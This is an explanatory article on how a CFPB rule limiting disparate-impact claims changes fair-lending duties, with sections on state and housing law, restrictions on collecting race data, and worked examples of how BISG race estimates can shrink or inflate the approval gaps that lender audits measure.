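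Plaintiffs may also disagree with lenders about what evidence can prove intent. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* reports that lenders will face claims only where emails, other documents or similar evidence show intentional bias. But the CFPB declined industry commenters' request to state that statistical imbalances alone can't establish disparate treatment, saying that courts were better placed to judge. The FTC likewise says it can look behind a supposedly neutral policy for a hidden motive.

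### What housing law and state law still require

The CFPB's rule interprets only the credit act. The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgage lending, because the Supreme Court has ruled that it does and an agency can't overrule the Court. A lender can therefore face a disparate-impact claim over a blind model that prices home loans, but might not face one over its model for credit cards. The plaintiffs in the first lawsuit object to this split, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026). Federal enforcement may be weak even in housing, since Husch Blackwell lists the housing department and the Justice Department among the agencies that have rejected or stepped back from disparate impact. But people who believe a mortgage lender has discriminated against them can themselves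 sue under the Fair Housing Act.

State law can also cover loans unrelated to housing. Massachusetts had already used its own powers in the settlement over Earnest's student loan model. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, including in lending. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that the attorneys general promised to keep enforcing these protections.

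New Jersey has gone further, with detailed disparate-impact rules that took effect in late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike them down. Its lawyers call the rules "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The association argues that the rules push lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

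The FTC's policy statement lends some support to that worry. The FTC says that its policy does not override state law, but also that complying with state law won't necessarily protect a company from federal action. A lender that closed a gap by giving one race an easier threshold could satisfy a state regulator and still be liable for disparate treatment, though it would run much less risk if it closed the gap by finding a better input.

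The credit act protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. This reduces the risk of relying on the new rule, but only for claims under that act.

### When may a lender ask about race?

To find out whether its model has a disparate impact by race, a lender has to know the race of its applicants, at least approximately. Regulation B, the CFPB's rules under the credit act, generally forbids lenders to ask for an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, to keep the information from people who might misuse it. The main exception is for home loans, where lenders must ask so that regulators can check for discrimination. Car lenders, credit card companies and most other consumer lenders have no such records.

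In 2010, Congress required lenders to also collect data on small-business applicants, but lawsuits and delays have held up the requirement. The CFPB revised its data-collection rule in a separate measure, which KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) says will not meaningfully change lenders' present obligations.

European Union data protection law also generally prevents companies from processing information about ethnicity, religion or health without a specific justification. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for developers of high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. They may process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be good enough. They must restrict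 access to the data, avoid passing it to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this exception to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them. Sex and age are not among the specially restricted categories, so a European lender can usually test for gaps by sex or age without relying on the exception. The exception doesn't oblige applicants to reveal their ethnicity, so a developer allowed to use the data could still have too little of it.

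### Estimating race from a surname and an address

US lenders and regulators often fill the gap with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with census data on how people with a given surname describe their race, then adjusts the probabilities according to where the applicant lives. For each race, the calculation is

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

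The symbol ∝ means that the results have to be scaled so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, and a Black person is twice as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. The weights are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for Black and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for white. The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore

1.2 / (1.2 + 0.4) = 75%

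"Twice as likely" means that the area contains twice as large a share of the country's Black people as of its white people. The area does not have to be mostly Black. For example, if the country has five white people for every Black person, the area has two Black residents for every five white ones.

The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, and that applicants resemble the general population. If white people with this surname and address were twice as likely as Black people to apply for the loan, the probability that the applicant is Black would fall from 75% to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 2), or 60%. Many Black and white Americans share the same surnames, so the method often relies heavily on the address to distinguish them.

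In 2014 the CFPB tested the method by checking its estimates against mortgage records, which contain the applicant's name and address and the race the lender recorded. But mortgage applicants tend to be better off than people who apply for other loans, so the method could be more or less accurate for those loans.

### How the estimates distort an audit

Errors in estimated race can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two areas. In one area, 80 applicants are Black and 20 are white, and in the other, 20 are Black and 80 are white. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the auditor knows only each applicant's area and these proportions.

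The auditor could label everyone in the mostly Black area as Black and everyone else as white. Or the auditor could count each person in the mostly Black area as 80% Black and 20% white, and each person in the other area as 20% Black and 80% white.

Now consider two possible lenders. One approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants wherever they live. The other approves 50% of everyone in the mostly Black area and 80% of everyone in the mostly white one. The gaps in approval rates, in percentage points, would be:

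| | True gap | Gap using labels | Gap using fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval depends only on race | 20 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Approval depends only on area | 18 | 30 | 18 |

When approval depends on race, labeling mixes 20 people of the other race into each group, which pulls the two approval rates together. Fractions shrink the gap even more, to 36% of its true size, because they treat a Black applicant and a white neighbor as equally likely to have been refused. That 36% is the share of the variance in race that area explains. When approval depends on area, labeling exaggerates the gap because it leaves out the Black applicants in the area with more approvals and the white applicants in the other area.

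Fractions measure the approval gap correctly if Black and white applicants with the same surname and address are approved at the same rate. They understate the gap if the Black applicants are approved less often than those white applicants, and overstate it if they are approved more often. The auditor can't tell which case applies without knowing people's race.

Even a model that ignores race will refuse more Black applicants than white applicants in the same neighborhood if the Black applicants have less credit history. The racial gaps that Coots and colleagues found may therefore be smaller than the true gaps.

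These distortions can change an audit's conclusion. The lender whose approvals depend only on race has a true ratio of 60/80, or 75%, which fails the four-fifths rule. But the ratio appears to be 84% when measured with labels and 90% with fractions, so the lender passes either way.

The FTC calls BISG a "dodgy" method, citing criticism of its high error rates for racial minorities. It objects that investigators who use BISG have to infer that a disparity exists before they can infer discrimination. That is a fair reason not to accuse a particular lender based on a small estimated gap, but a poor reason to assume that the true gap is smaller, since the errors can also hide discrimination. Fisher's exact test, which the FTC also lists among its "suspect methodologies", is a standard way to calculate how likely a gap would be to arise by chance, and it works just as well when race is known.

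### Why lenders may keep testing

Before the CFPB changed its rule, lenders that wanted to avoid disparate-impact claims had reason to analyze their policies, approvals, prices and marketing by group. Some lenders supported the change but asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating the makeup of their applicant pools. They said they needed the estimates to comply with state and housing laws and to plan lending in underserved communities. The CFPB declined to write this into the regulation, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed and that it had no authority over the other laws.

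An anonymous commenter predicted that the rule would hardly change how banks organize their fair lending programs, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate-impact claims. That prediction is most plausible for a large bank that makes mortgages in many states. A company that offers only personal loans, in states without disparate-impact laws of their own, now has much less reason to pay for an audit. Federal supervision has also weakened. Cooley reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations.

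A lender may also worry that an audit will produce evidence against it. Congress tried to reduce this fear in 1996 by making the results of some self-tests confidential if the lender corrects the problems it finds. But Regulation B limits this protection to tests that create new information, such as sending trained testers to pose as borrowers. The protection doesn't cover a statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is how a lender would normally check a model. If such an analysis finds a large gap, the lender may have to give the results to a plaintiff, a risk it can avoid by not running the analysis.
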